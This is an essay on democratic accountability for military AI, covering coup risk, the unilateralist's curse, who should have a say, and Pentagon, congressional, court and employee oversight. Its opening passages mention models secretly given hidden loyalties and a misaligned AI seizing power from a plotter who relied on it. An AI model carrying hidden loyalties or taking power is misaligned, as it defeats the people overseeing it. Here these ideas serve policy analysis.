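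A plotter would also have to trust the AI. One commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to take power would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with goals of its own, to seize it. The plotter could not easily use humans to keep the AI in check while using the AI to bypass humans. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but anyone careless enough to go ahead would endanger everyone else too.

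Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to check their models for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers should protect better against hidden loyalties than against ordinary errors. Two companies may train their models on similar texts and end up with the same errors, but a loyalty that one company secretly put into its model would not appear in a competitor's. Using several providers offers less protection against a head of state, who could demand obedience from all of them.

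The disputed clause in OpenAI's contract called for "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI says it rejected the wording. American soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a model that hardly ever refuses provides no such check. The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want such a model, because one that refuses legitimate military work is of little use, and nothing suggests that anyone was planning a coup. But governments could gradually remove the check for practical reasons like this, without any plot. Leaving refusals entirely to the companies isn't safe either, since the report lists their leaders among the potential plotters.

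### Why more actors can be worse

If *n* actors can each take some dangerous step alone, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 5 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 23 percent with five actors and 64 percent with twenty. To keep the risk at 23 percent with twenty actors, each would have to reduce its chance of acting to about 1.3 percent.

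The problem remains even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take a step that affects the others. Suppose the step is a cyberattack on a hostile state's missile controls. Each actor estimates whether the attack would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too high. Since one actor is enough to carry it out, the most optimistic actor effectively decides for everyone, and the attack happens more often than it should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

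Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage actors from going ahead alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that actors who know they are fallible can correct for the curse. A government could, for example, treat its allies' decision to hold back as evidence that its own estimate is too high. But governments often keep such plans secret, so a minister may not know that four allies have already considered the attack and rejected it.

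*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who exposes an abuse, as well as someone who does harm. The balance of benefit and harm is probably different for military force, because a government can usually correct a mistaken disclosure more easily than a mistaken missile strike.

An experiment with language models suggests how the number of players and communication between them might affect the risk of war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two players repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. War broke out in 65 percent of the games. Adding a third player raised this to 81.3 percent. If each player had remained just as likely to attack, a third would still have raised the rate to about 79 percent (1 − 0.35^1.5), so the extra player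 hardly seems to have made the others more aggressive. When two players could exchange non-binding messages, war broke out in only 42.5 percent of games. Communication therefore reduced war by more than removing the third player did. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave the same way.

A small number of actors may also find it easier to reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Five states form 10 pairs that might distrust each other, while twenty form 190. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But a deal between two parties doesn't bind anyone else. American officials complained that the treaty did not limit China before the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Software is also harder to inspect, even among a few parties, because a copy of a model is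 easier to hide than a missile factory.

### Who can act and who must consent

The arguments for few and for many deciders seem to conflict partly because they are about different groups of people. The unilateralist's curse is about how many actors can take a dangerous step on their own, while the fear of a coup is about how many people a leader needs to cooperate, or who can at least object in time. A government can let only a few actors take such a step alone and still make its leader depend on the cooperation of many people, or give many people time to object.

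Each actor in the table is assumed to have a 5 percent chance of favouring a rash act and a 90 percent chance of supporting a useful one, and to judge independently of the others.

| Number of actors | Chance of a rash act if anyone can act alone | Chance of a rash act if all must agree | Chance of a useful act if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 23% | About 1 in 3 million | 59% |
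| 20 | 64% | Practically zero | 12% |

Adding people who can act alone makes a rash act more likely. Adding people who must agree before anyone acts makes it much less likely, but they will also block many useful acts. This problem is familiar in UN talks on autonomous weapons, where states decide by consensus. Requiring only a majority, or giving people a right to object without a veto, would block fewer useful acts.

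An incident during the Cuban missile crisis shows how requiring more than one person's consent can restrain the use of a weapon. In October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, apparently unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped talk him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. But if he could have fired without consulting anyone, Arkhipov's judgment would not have mattered.

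Requiring several people to consent protects against mistakes only if they think independently. If five officials each ask the same model whether a strike is justified, and it wrongly tells them all that it is, the chance that all five approve is far higher than the one in three million expected if they judged independently. Five officials might then be little better than one. A second approver should therefore have different information or different software, and enough time to disagree.

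Requiring several people's agreement can also be too slow. As Emil Michael pointed out in defending the Pentagon's position, nobody can convene a committee while a drone swarm approaches a base. The people whose consent matters could instead approve the rules for such defences in advance and review how officers used them. A planned attack on another country usually leaves more time, and mistakes in it are harder to undo, so the case for requiring several people's agreement is much stronger there.

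The same distinction applies to access. Davidson and colleagues want more stakeholders to have the most capable systems, and whether this risks the unilateralist's curse seems to depend on what the access allows. A legislature's staff could use a model to examine a ministry's plans without gaining any power to launch an attack. Publishing a model's weights, however, lets any military use the model as well as letting outsiders check it.

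The Pentagon added suppliers for its classified networks in 2026, but this did not increase the number of people who can order a strike, so the unilateralist's curse is not an argument against it. "All lawful uses" clauses are more worrying, because they reduce the number of parties who can object. Anthropic's two exclusions at least gave someone outside the government grounds to object. A company is a poor choice for that role, but if the Pentagon removes the company's right to object without giving a similar right to anyone else, there is one fewer check on rash decisions.

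## Should people outside the deal have a say?

Requiring more people to agree can make a rash attack less likely, but that argument depends on wider participation leading to better decisions. Some philosophers hold that people can have a right to a say even if it would not improve the decision. They have mostly written about borders, pollution and trade, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to military AI.

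### Affected interests

The simplest argument is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace this idea to Roman law. They also describe an influential modern version by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them.

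He needed the word "possibly" to avoid a circle. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who gets to vote. If a government considers bombing a city and decides against it, the residents are not harmed, but they had a great deal at stake while the government was deciding. The electorate therefore has to include everyone whom any of the options could affect.

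That soon includes nearly everyone. A faulty warning system could start a war that raises bread prices in Cairo, so people there should apparently vote on which system the Pentagon buys. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it can't be used to draw boundaries between electorates, which was the principle's original purpose.

Mark Warren, a contributor to *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), would give people a say only when a decision affects their essential interests, meaning their ability to govern their own lives and develop their capacities. Residents of a bombed city would qualify, but people facing higher bread prices would not unless they went hungry. He adds that people can have influence without a vote, such as by protesting, going to court or having an advocacy group speak for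 them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, would instead weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects that person. A city's residents would then have the heaviest votes on whether to bomb it. Warren doubts that the public would ever accept unequal votes, because people see an equal vote as recognition of their equal worth.

Goodin now proposes an extra tier of government with limited powers. Everyone a state affects beyond its borders, including by waging war, would help elect it. He thinks giving each person one vote would be fair if this body dealt with many subjects, so that people with a lot at stake in one had less at stake in another. A body that dealt only with military AI wouldn't meet that condition, because people who live where the wars are fought would have the most at stake in every decision.

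Anna Stilz, a critic of the principle in the same book, uses a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose to one woman. Her choice deeply affects all of them, but hardly anyone thinks they should vote on it. Stilz concludes that some decisions belong to a person or a group even when outsiders have a lot at stake. This seems right when a ministry chooses between two equally safe suppliers, even though its choice may ruin the losing bidder. Her argument is a poor defence of bombing, because she accepts that duties of justice limit the right to decide and that states must not impose significant harm on outsiders.

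### Coercion and domination

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from the narrower principle that a state must justify coercion democratically to the people it coerces, by letting them take part in the decision as free equals. He argues that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should take part in setting them.

He singles out coercion because it always puts one person under another's will, even if it leaves that person with plenty of good options. Coercion can be a threat, or an act of force that directly removes options without making a demand. Many actions seriously affect people without coercing them, such as when a rich country stops buying a foreign farmer's wheat, which may bankrupt him.

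Philip Pettit (2016) argues in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* that people are unfree if someone else can interfere at will in their basic choices, even if that person never does so, because they then depend on the other's goodwill. He calls this domination. A despot who treats people well still dominates them. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

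This view also covers a great many people, because a nuclear power could attack almost any country, with or without AI, and so has some unchecked power over most of humanity. But Pettit wants international rules that restrain strong states and companies, and he encourages weaker states to band together, which is a more modest remedy than a global electorate.

### Four people

| Person | Affected interests | Coercion | Domination |
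|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian in a bombed city | Very strong claim | Strong claim, unless only lasting coercion counts | Strong claim to protection |
| Citizen of the state using the system | Some claim, often with less at stake | Claim as someone subject to the state's laws | Claim if the public can't control the system |
| Citizen of an ally that depends on the supplier | Depends on what losing the service would do | Usually little or none | Strong claim |
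| Enemy soldier | Very strong claim | Strong claim on its face | Claim against force outside shared rules |

The theories agree most about the civilian, but the coercion view can make the civilian's claim depend on how long the coercion lasts. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* replies to Abizadeh that a state needs democratic approval only from people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. Someone bombed for six weeks would then have a weaker claim than someone living under occupation for years. This is hard to accept if the claim includes protection from harm, but easier if it is only a claim to a vote, because people being bombed need the bombing to stop more than they need a vote.

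A related principle, which gives a say to everyone subject to a state's laws, has stranger results. Goodin notes that states often claim a right to prosecute terrorism anywhere. A suspected militant abroad might therefore be subject to American law and have a claim to vote on it, while a farm worker injured in a strike on that militant might have none. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find that even the best version of this principle has serious difficulties, and suggest treating it as part of the affected-interests principle.

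For citizens, the main disagreement is about power the Pentagon has but doesn't use. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. If that is true, nobody's interests have suffered yet, and secret surveillance doesn't coerce people who never learn of it. Pettit would still object if only the department's good intentions prevented abuse. He thinks citizens should be able to regard a policy they dislike as "tough luck", the result of a process they control together. They can't easily see the contract that way, because they aren't allowed to read it.

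Pettit's argument is also the most useful one for citizens of an allied country. He argues that a stronger state or a multinational company can dominate a whole people, which makes each citizen less free because their government no longer answers only to them. In dealings between free peoples, nobody should be "forced to adopt the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". Ukraine's request to Elon Musk for Starlink coverage near Sevastopol fails that test, whether or not he was right to refuse it. Abizadeh's principle is of little help here, because a company that declines to provide a service is not a state using force. But Pettit protects only choices that every people could enjoy at once. These probably include defending one's own territory. They do not include invading a neighbour, so an ally has no complaint if a supplier refuses to help it start a war.

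The enemy soldier is the hardest case. An attack may kill him, and no effect or use of force is greater than that. Yet on the traditional view of war, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as largely led by international law, combatants may be targeted and civilians may not. *Hands up who wants to die* explains the reasoning behind this view, which is that soldiers aren't responsible for their government's decision to fight, so they may kill and be killed whichever side is in the right. Pettit's theory can explain why the soldier has no say in the attack, since force that follows rules binding both armies is not arbitrary. But the soldier still has a claim to the protection of those rules. The law forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so he has a strong interest in whether an autonomous weapon can recognise a white flag.

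### The case against giving outsiders a say

An elected government can reply that it already has a mandate. *On War and Democracy* explains that when citizens ask what right their rulers have to give orders, democratic rulers can answer "you chose us". A mandate may even affect whether a war is justified. Lazar, in *Authorization and The Morality of War*, argues that lacking the approval of one's own community counts morally against fighting, so the same war might be proportionate if a democracy fights it and disproportionate otherwise. Many philosophers doubt that authority matters so much, though *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War* (2017) suggests they may be too quick to dismiss it.

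But a government's mandate comes from the people it fights for. Iranians did not choose the American government, so it can't justify its decisions to them the way it does to Americans. American voters can't consent on Iranians' behalf, however large the majority. Even Americans never voted on the terms of the AI contracts.

Humanitarian law is a better answer, because it protects outsiders directly. Governments on many sides of many wars negotiated it, so it isn't simply the work of powerful states. At the Geneva conference of 1974 to 1977, which produced much of the modern law on protecting civilians, governments let national liberation movements join the debates, though not vote.

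This reply is partly right, because humanitarian law does a good deal to take people's interests into account. Stilz distinguishes this from giving them influence over a decision, and there are two gaps. A government that its people don't control can't really consent for them, so Iran's signature on a treaty is weak evidence of what Iranians would accept. And the law leaves the attacker to judge what harm is excessive and what precautions are feasible, usually on evidence that victims never see. Stilz prefers international courts and regulators to a global vote, and suggests that affected people might contest or appeal a regulator's decisions, but survivors of air strikes rarely have any similar recourse.

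The objection from enmity rules out some proposals. A country under attack can't let the attacker's population vote on its defence, and no theory of democracy should require it to. But the objection applies only to control of the fighting. States can agree on general rules in peacetime, before they know who their enemies will be, and can compensate victims after a war without giving up any control.

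Many people whom strikes endanger aren't enemies. American forces in Somalia fight alongside its government, and a Somali herder near a target is on neither side. Some interventions are supposed to rescue local people. For those, Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* discusses a proposal to include deliberative polling in the decision to intervene, where a sample of people learn about the issue and discuss it before giving their views. This would make the decision less arbitrary. It would also make interventions harder to authorise, which might be a drawback if people needed rescuing quickly. Polling people under a violent government would be dangerous, and sometimes impossible.

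Secrecy saves lives. An enemy who knew tonight's targets could move them, and one who knew how software recognises a missile launcher could disguise it as a lorry. But most targets stop being secret once a missile has hit them, and general rules seldom reveal much. An enemy gains nothing from learning that officers must check the age of every target record. A weakness in a model still in use may need to stay secret for longer, but an independent judge could examine it in private. The need for secrecy therefore justifies delaying or restricting some disclosures, but not letting the ministry that made a mistake decide alone whether it is ever disclosed.

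### Five forms of having a say

People who disagree about whether outsiders should have a say may have different things in mind.

| Form | What it allows someone to do | Who has a good claim to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Help choose the rules or the people who make them | Citizens of the state using the system |
| Veto | Block a decision alone | An ally, over the use of its own bases and data |
| Consultation | Give views before others decide | Dependent allies, and civilians who may face the weapons, on general rules |
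| Right to reasons | Demand a justification and have someone independent check it | All four people, though often only after the event |
| Right to redress | Demand an investigation, a correction or compensation | Civilians above all, and anyone attacked or watched unlawfully |

The case for giving foreigners a vote is reasonable in principle but weak in practice. Fung and Gray recall that a Latin American friend of the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. This could add billions of voters, and it might not protect the people who need it most. Stilz imagines 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voting together on pollution that blows from Peru into Bolivia. If the Peruvians care more about their jobs, they will outvote the Bolivians. In a vote on a war between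 their countries, about 340 million Americans could outvote 90 million Iranians in the same way.

A veto would give outsiders too much power, because one hostile voter could prevent a country from defending itself. An ally may refuse to let another state use its own territory or data, but that state can still fight without them.

Consultation suits decisions that will govern many future strikes, such as what a weapon must be able to recognise before an army may use it. It is too slow for a single attack and usually impossible with an enemy. Officials may also listen and then do what they had already planned. A right to reasons helps, because it obliges them to explain why they rejected what they heard.

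The rights to reasons and redress have the broadest support. All three theories favour them, and neither right gives an enemy any control over a war. Pettit's argument also shows why they should be rights. The American military can refuse to pay a bereaved family, so the family has to ask for payment as a favour. If the family could claim the money in court, it might receive the same sum, but it would no longer depend on the military's goodwill.

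Stilz would object to calling all of this "a say". She points out that a benevolent monarch could consider people's interests and hear their pleas while keeping all the power. The objection is fair, because a right to reasons or redress limits the people in power without letting anyone else share it, and compensation can't help those who have been killed. These rights are the best-supported minimum for people outside the deal, but they are no substitute for the vote that citizens of the state using the system already have.

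### A public with authority over AI

Abiri sees the underlying problem as a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide the principles governing how AI behaves. He argues that companies can't excuse this by calling public participation impractical. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Roughly half of the resulting document overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution never mentions the experiment.

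The experiment shows that ordinary people can help write such principles, but not how they could gain authority, since Anthropic chose the method and remained free to ignore the result. The participants were also all American, and they were writing rules for a general chatbot rather than a targeting system.

Abiri's diagnosis fits military AI better across borders than within them. Congress already has authority over the Pentagon, and the United States lacks detailed rules mostly because Congress hasn't used it. But no elected body has authority over both the Pentagon and the people it bombs. Melissa Williams, another contributor to Fung and Gray, explains why arguments about affected or coerced people can't create such a body. Such arguments can show that existing power is illegitimate, but a new political community needs people who depend on one another over a long period and recognise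 that they do. Her example is La Vía Campesina, a movement of peasants in many countries that campaigned for a United Nations declaration of their rights.

People affected by military AI may find it harder to unite than peasants did. A family in Minab might want a targeting system to be slower and more cautious, while a Ukrainian officer under fire might want it to be faster. Both depend on decisions made in Washington and California, but they may never agree on what to ask for. A state could still give each of them a right to reasons and redress.

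## What can legislatures, courts and employees change?

A right to reasons or redress is useful only if an institution will enforce it. Several institutions in the states that supply military AI might do so, starting with defence ministries, which write most of the detailed rules for their own forces.

### Rules the Pentagon makes for itself

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that this doesn't require anyone to control the weapon directly. A person can assess the area and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

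Everyone who can approve an autonomous weapon, waive its review or rewrite the review rule works in the same department. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military uses it. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review for an "urgent military need".

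Some weapons don't need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast attacks, so the directive already allows for a case like Emil Michael's example of a drone swarm approaching a base. The directive covers weapons but not decision-support software, so it does not govern how a system like Maven proposes targets.

The core of the directive survived three changes of president, but it may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements for AI. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing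 or limited commanders' judgment.

There is a case for revising the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreement on what the term means, and argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions without starting again. But in his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which gives little reason to expect a stricter rule.

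NSPM-11 also weakens the limits that suppliers set. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The president used the same memorandum to reopen the Pentagon's own rule.

Congress has made it harder to loosen the directive unnoticed. The defence law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The law for 2025 added annual reports, until 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The law for 2026 requires the department to tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and expected duration. However, Basumallik and colleagues note that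 the Pentagon need not send an update if it extends a waiver. None of these duties lets the committees block the Pentagon's decisions, but members will learn of them in time to object.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting people in war, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States and Israel, the two countries with the best-documented use of AI in targeting, have not ratified it, and neither has Iran. The Pentagon has, however, reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

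Each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret, so outsiders rarely learn whether a review changed anything. States also disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a "means or method of warfare". If a ministry decides that it doesn't, its lawyers may review only the missile and not the software that proposes targets. Language models are also difficult to review because an update can change a model's behaviour after the lawyers have finished.

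### The defence bill for 2027

Congress can impose bans as well as ask for reports. Its best opportunity is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defence policy bill that it nearly always passes. The 2019 act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act banned the Chinese AI model DeepSeek.

The 2026 act also ordered the Pentagon to design a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. This is very slow, given that the department wants new models within 30 days of their release. The definition of a major system excludes anything with fewer than 500 users a year, so a specialised tool used only by a small targeting cell could escape the requirement, however many strikes it supported.

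Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares bills on military AI that several senators introduced in May and June 2026, before the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its draft for 2027. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that an AI system used to apply force makes errors no more often than trained people. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. Either requirement could add to the few accuracy figures published for Maven, which don't separate missed targets from false alarms.

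The committee finished its draft on June 10 and mostly followed a different bill, from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted that text, which suggests that rules on military AI need not divide the parties. The House was working on its own version, which it passed on July 22. The two chambers' early drafts took quite different approaches:

| | House draft | Senate committee draft |
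|---|---|---|
| Policy on autonomous weapons | Pentagon must update it within a year | Congress would set detailed requirements and write the existing review into law |
| Human role | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | Appropriate human judgment, supervision and a way to stop the system |
| Failures | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
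| Wider use of AI | A framework for deploying models rapidly | Pentagon urged to "maximize uses" |

The House entries come from a subcommittee text published by the House Armed Services Committee and from Basumallik and colleagues' comparison. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate draft, which would also have banned AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the draft's requirements for model reviews and privacy assessments, but the Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democrats' bills.

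The most useful part of the Senate draft for people outside the deal was probably a requirement that systems keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets. An investigator could use these records to find out whether software had flagged a building and why. Survivors would still need a way to get the findings, which the draft did not obviously provide.

The draft had other weaknesses. It did not firmly define "appropriate" human judgment, and a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft said the same phrase in a related bill was a loophole that could make the law meaningless. It relied heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Coons–Reed bill was mainly about autonomous weapons, so rules based on it might not cover a decision-support system like Maven.

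A more basic problem, according to Just Security, is that the senators' bills rely on human judgment as the main safeguard but don't specify how much time or information a person needs to exercise it. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations in a day could comply with most of the bills. Human judgment also doesn't help if people ignore what they know. By July, reports indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on Minab.

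On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Both chambers still had to pass identical wording before the president could sign it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had released a version that day and that some differences remained.

The committee's announcement did not list what the negotiators had kept or dropped. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and research include a pilot programme for protecting the data in AI systems, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a plan for drone-based reconnaissance units. Judging by their headings, these sections are about acquiring and securing AI, not restraining it. The Senate's rules on human judgment, incident records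 and nuclear launch do not appear in those two titles. The negotiators may still have kept them, because earlier defence acts and the House draft put similar rules in later titles, but it is too early to count them as protections.

Even a signed law depends on the Pentagon's cooperation. Michael Klare, a specialist in arms control, told Responsible Statecraft that the department "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to. Congress can still apply some pressure. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate version would restrict officials' travel until they met certain objectives. The penalty is small, but it would affect officials sooner than a critical report would.

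The Pentagon can also act before Congress has finished. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that the department was already setting deadlines for a new autonomous warfare command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The two sides largely agreed here, since the Senate Armed Services Committee had listed permission for a similar command among the achievements of its draft. But Congress will find it harder to attach conditions once the command has staff and a budget.

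### Better rules or more expertise?

Critics of the current system disagree about what Congress should do first. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called in October for strong guardrails in the 2027 bill to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops AI. That same week, Toh and Mullins wrote that they wanted the government to regain the technical ability to supervise what it buys. They note that government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons in the Second World War, and they date the shift to outsourcing to the late 1970s.

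Congress could pass rules on military AI within a year, while rebuilding a technical workforce would probably take most of a decade. But rules are hard to enforce without people who understand the systems. A requirement to record how software chose a target does little good if the military rents the platform and can't tell whether the records are complete.

Expertise inside the Pentagon would make the department less dependent on Palantir but no more answerable to the public, a limit Toh and Mullins don't fully address. If the aim is to restore democratic control, Congress needs its own engineers. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money. Other congressional offices have since taken on some of that work, but staff who want to question a claim about Maven's error rate still depend largely on what the Pentagon chooses to disclose.

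### Europe's rules and the military exclusion

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious general law on AI, but Article 2 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. EU governments insisted on this exclusion partly because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state. The act's preamble also says that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

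The act exempts systems intended "exclusively" for military use, such as a targeting system built only for an army. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the act covers the system, though not the army's use of it. The French company Mistral therefore has to meet the EU's requirements for the general-purpose models it sells in Europe, even though the act doesn't regulate what French soldiers do with them. Soldiers may benefit indirectly if those requirements make a model more reliable.

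Civilian AI law elsewhere would not fill the gap. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. They found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the jurisdictions studied can act on what they find.

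Some national parliaments have powers over military AI that Congress doesn't use. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, and its budget committee has long had to approve each defence purchase above €25 million. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, would all have exceeded that threshold several times over. The governing parties normally have a majority on the committee, so it rarely refuses, but ministers must explain each large contract to elected members before signing it.

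Britain gives its parliament much less control. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons as a first step towards regulating them, but the government declined two months later. Britain carries out the legal reviews that Article 36 requires but doesn't publish them. Its forces follow an internal policy on responsible AI that ministers can change without a vote, much as Hegseth can change Directive 3000.09.

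### Who can get a hearing in court?

Courts can order a government to stop a practice, which a legislative committee usually can't. But American courts will hear a case only from someone who can show a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government was intercepting their calls with people abroad, because they could not prove that it was. Anyone worried about secret surveillance with AI would face the same problem, since the secrecy would make it hard to prove they had been watched.

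Anthropic had no such difficulty, because it could point to lost business. As a result, the most thorough court examination of military AI so far was about the treatment of a supplier.

Foreign victims face an even higher barrier. In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed two men, one of them a preacher who had spoken out against al-Qaeda. Their family sued, and in 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it thought judges should not second-guess the government's choice of targets. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but called congressional oversight "a joke" and objected that Congress was not checking the government's choices either.

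Courts in two European countries have been more willing to consider such claims. Relatives of the men killed in Yemen also sued Germany, because the United States relays drone data through its air base at Ramstein. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint. But it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if the case has a sufficient link to Germany and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of humanitarian law. A future plaintiff could use that principle against a state that hosts another country's targeting software.

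Dutch judges went further over ordinary weapons. In February 2024 an appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, in a case brought by three campaign groups. In October 2025 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the government, not the courts, had to decide on the licence. But it told the government to reassess the risk of violations and kept the ban, by then about 20 months old, in place in the meantime. The ban had less practical effect than its length suggests, because Dutch parts could still reach Israel through the United States, and access to an AI model would be even easier to reroute.

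### Lawsuits that reveal information

A lawsuit may make facts public even if it can't stop a strike. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit against xAI. According to Just Security, the officer disclosed that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped the military send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in Iran. No congressional committee had made that public.

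Freedom-of-information suits can force agencies to release records. Anyone in the world can request records under the American law, so an Iranian or a Somali has the same formal right as a voter in Ohio. In practice, a requester needs patience and usually a lawyer. The Intercept got the contracts it requested only after suing, and agencies can withhold classified material and trade secrets, which together cover much of what a victim would want to know.

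These suits have occasionally changed how decisions are made. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. At first it met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and a judge ruled in 2019 that the commission had to release records and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings. By the time the meetings opened, the commission had already settled much of its approach. The public could watch for a little over a year, until the commission finished its work in 2021.

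### Employees

The best-known protest by technology workers led Google to leave Project Maven, but the project continued without it. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and adopted the principles that kept it out of weapons work. Those principles lasted until February 2025.

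The Pentagon lost very little when Google left Project Maven after its employees protested. Palantir quickly took over Google's role, and Microsoft and Amazon also worked on Maven. The protest may have moved the work to a company whose staff were less likely to object. Toh and Mullins note that the controversy made people argue about automating war, but much less about whether the military should outsource it.

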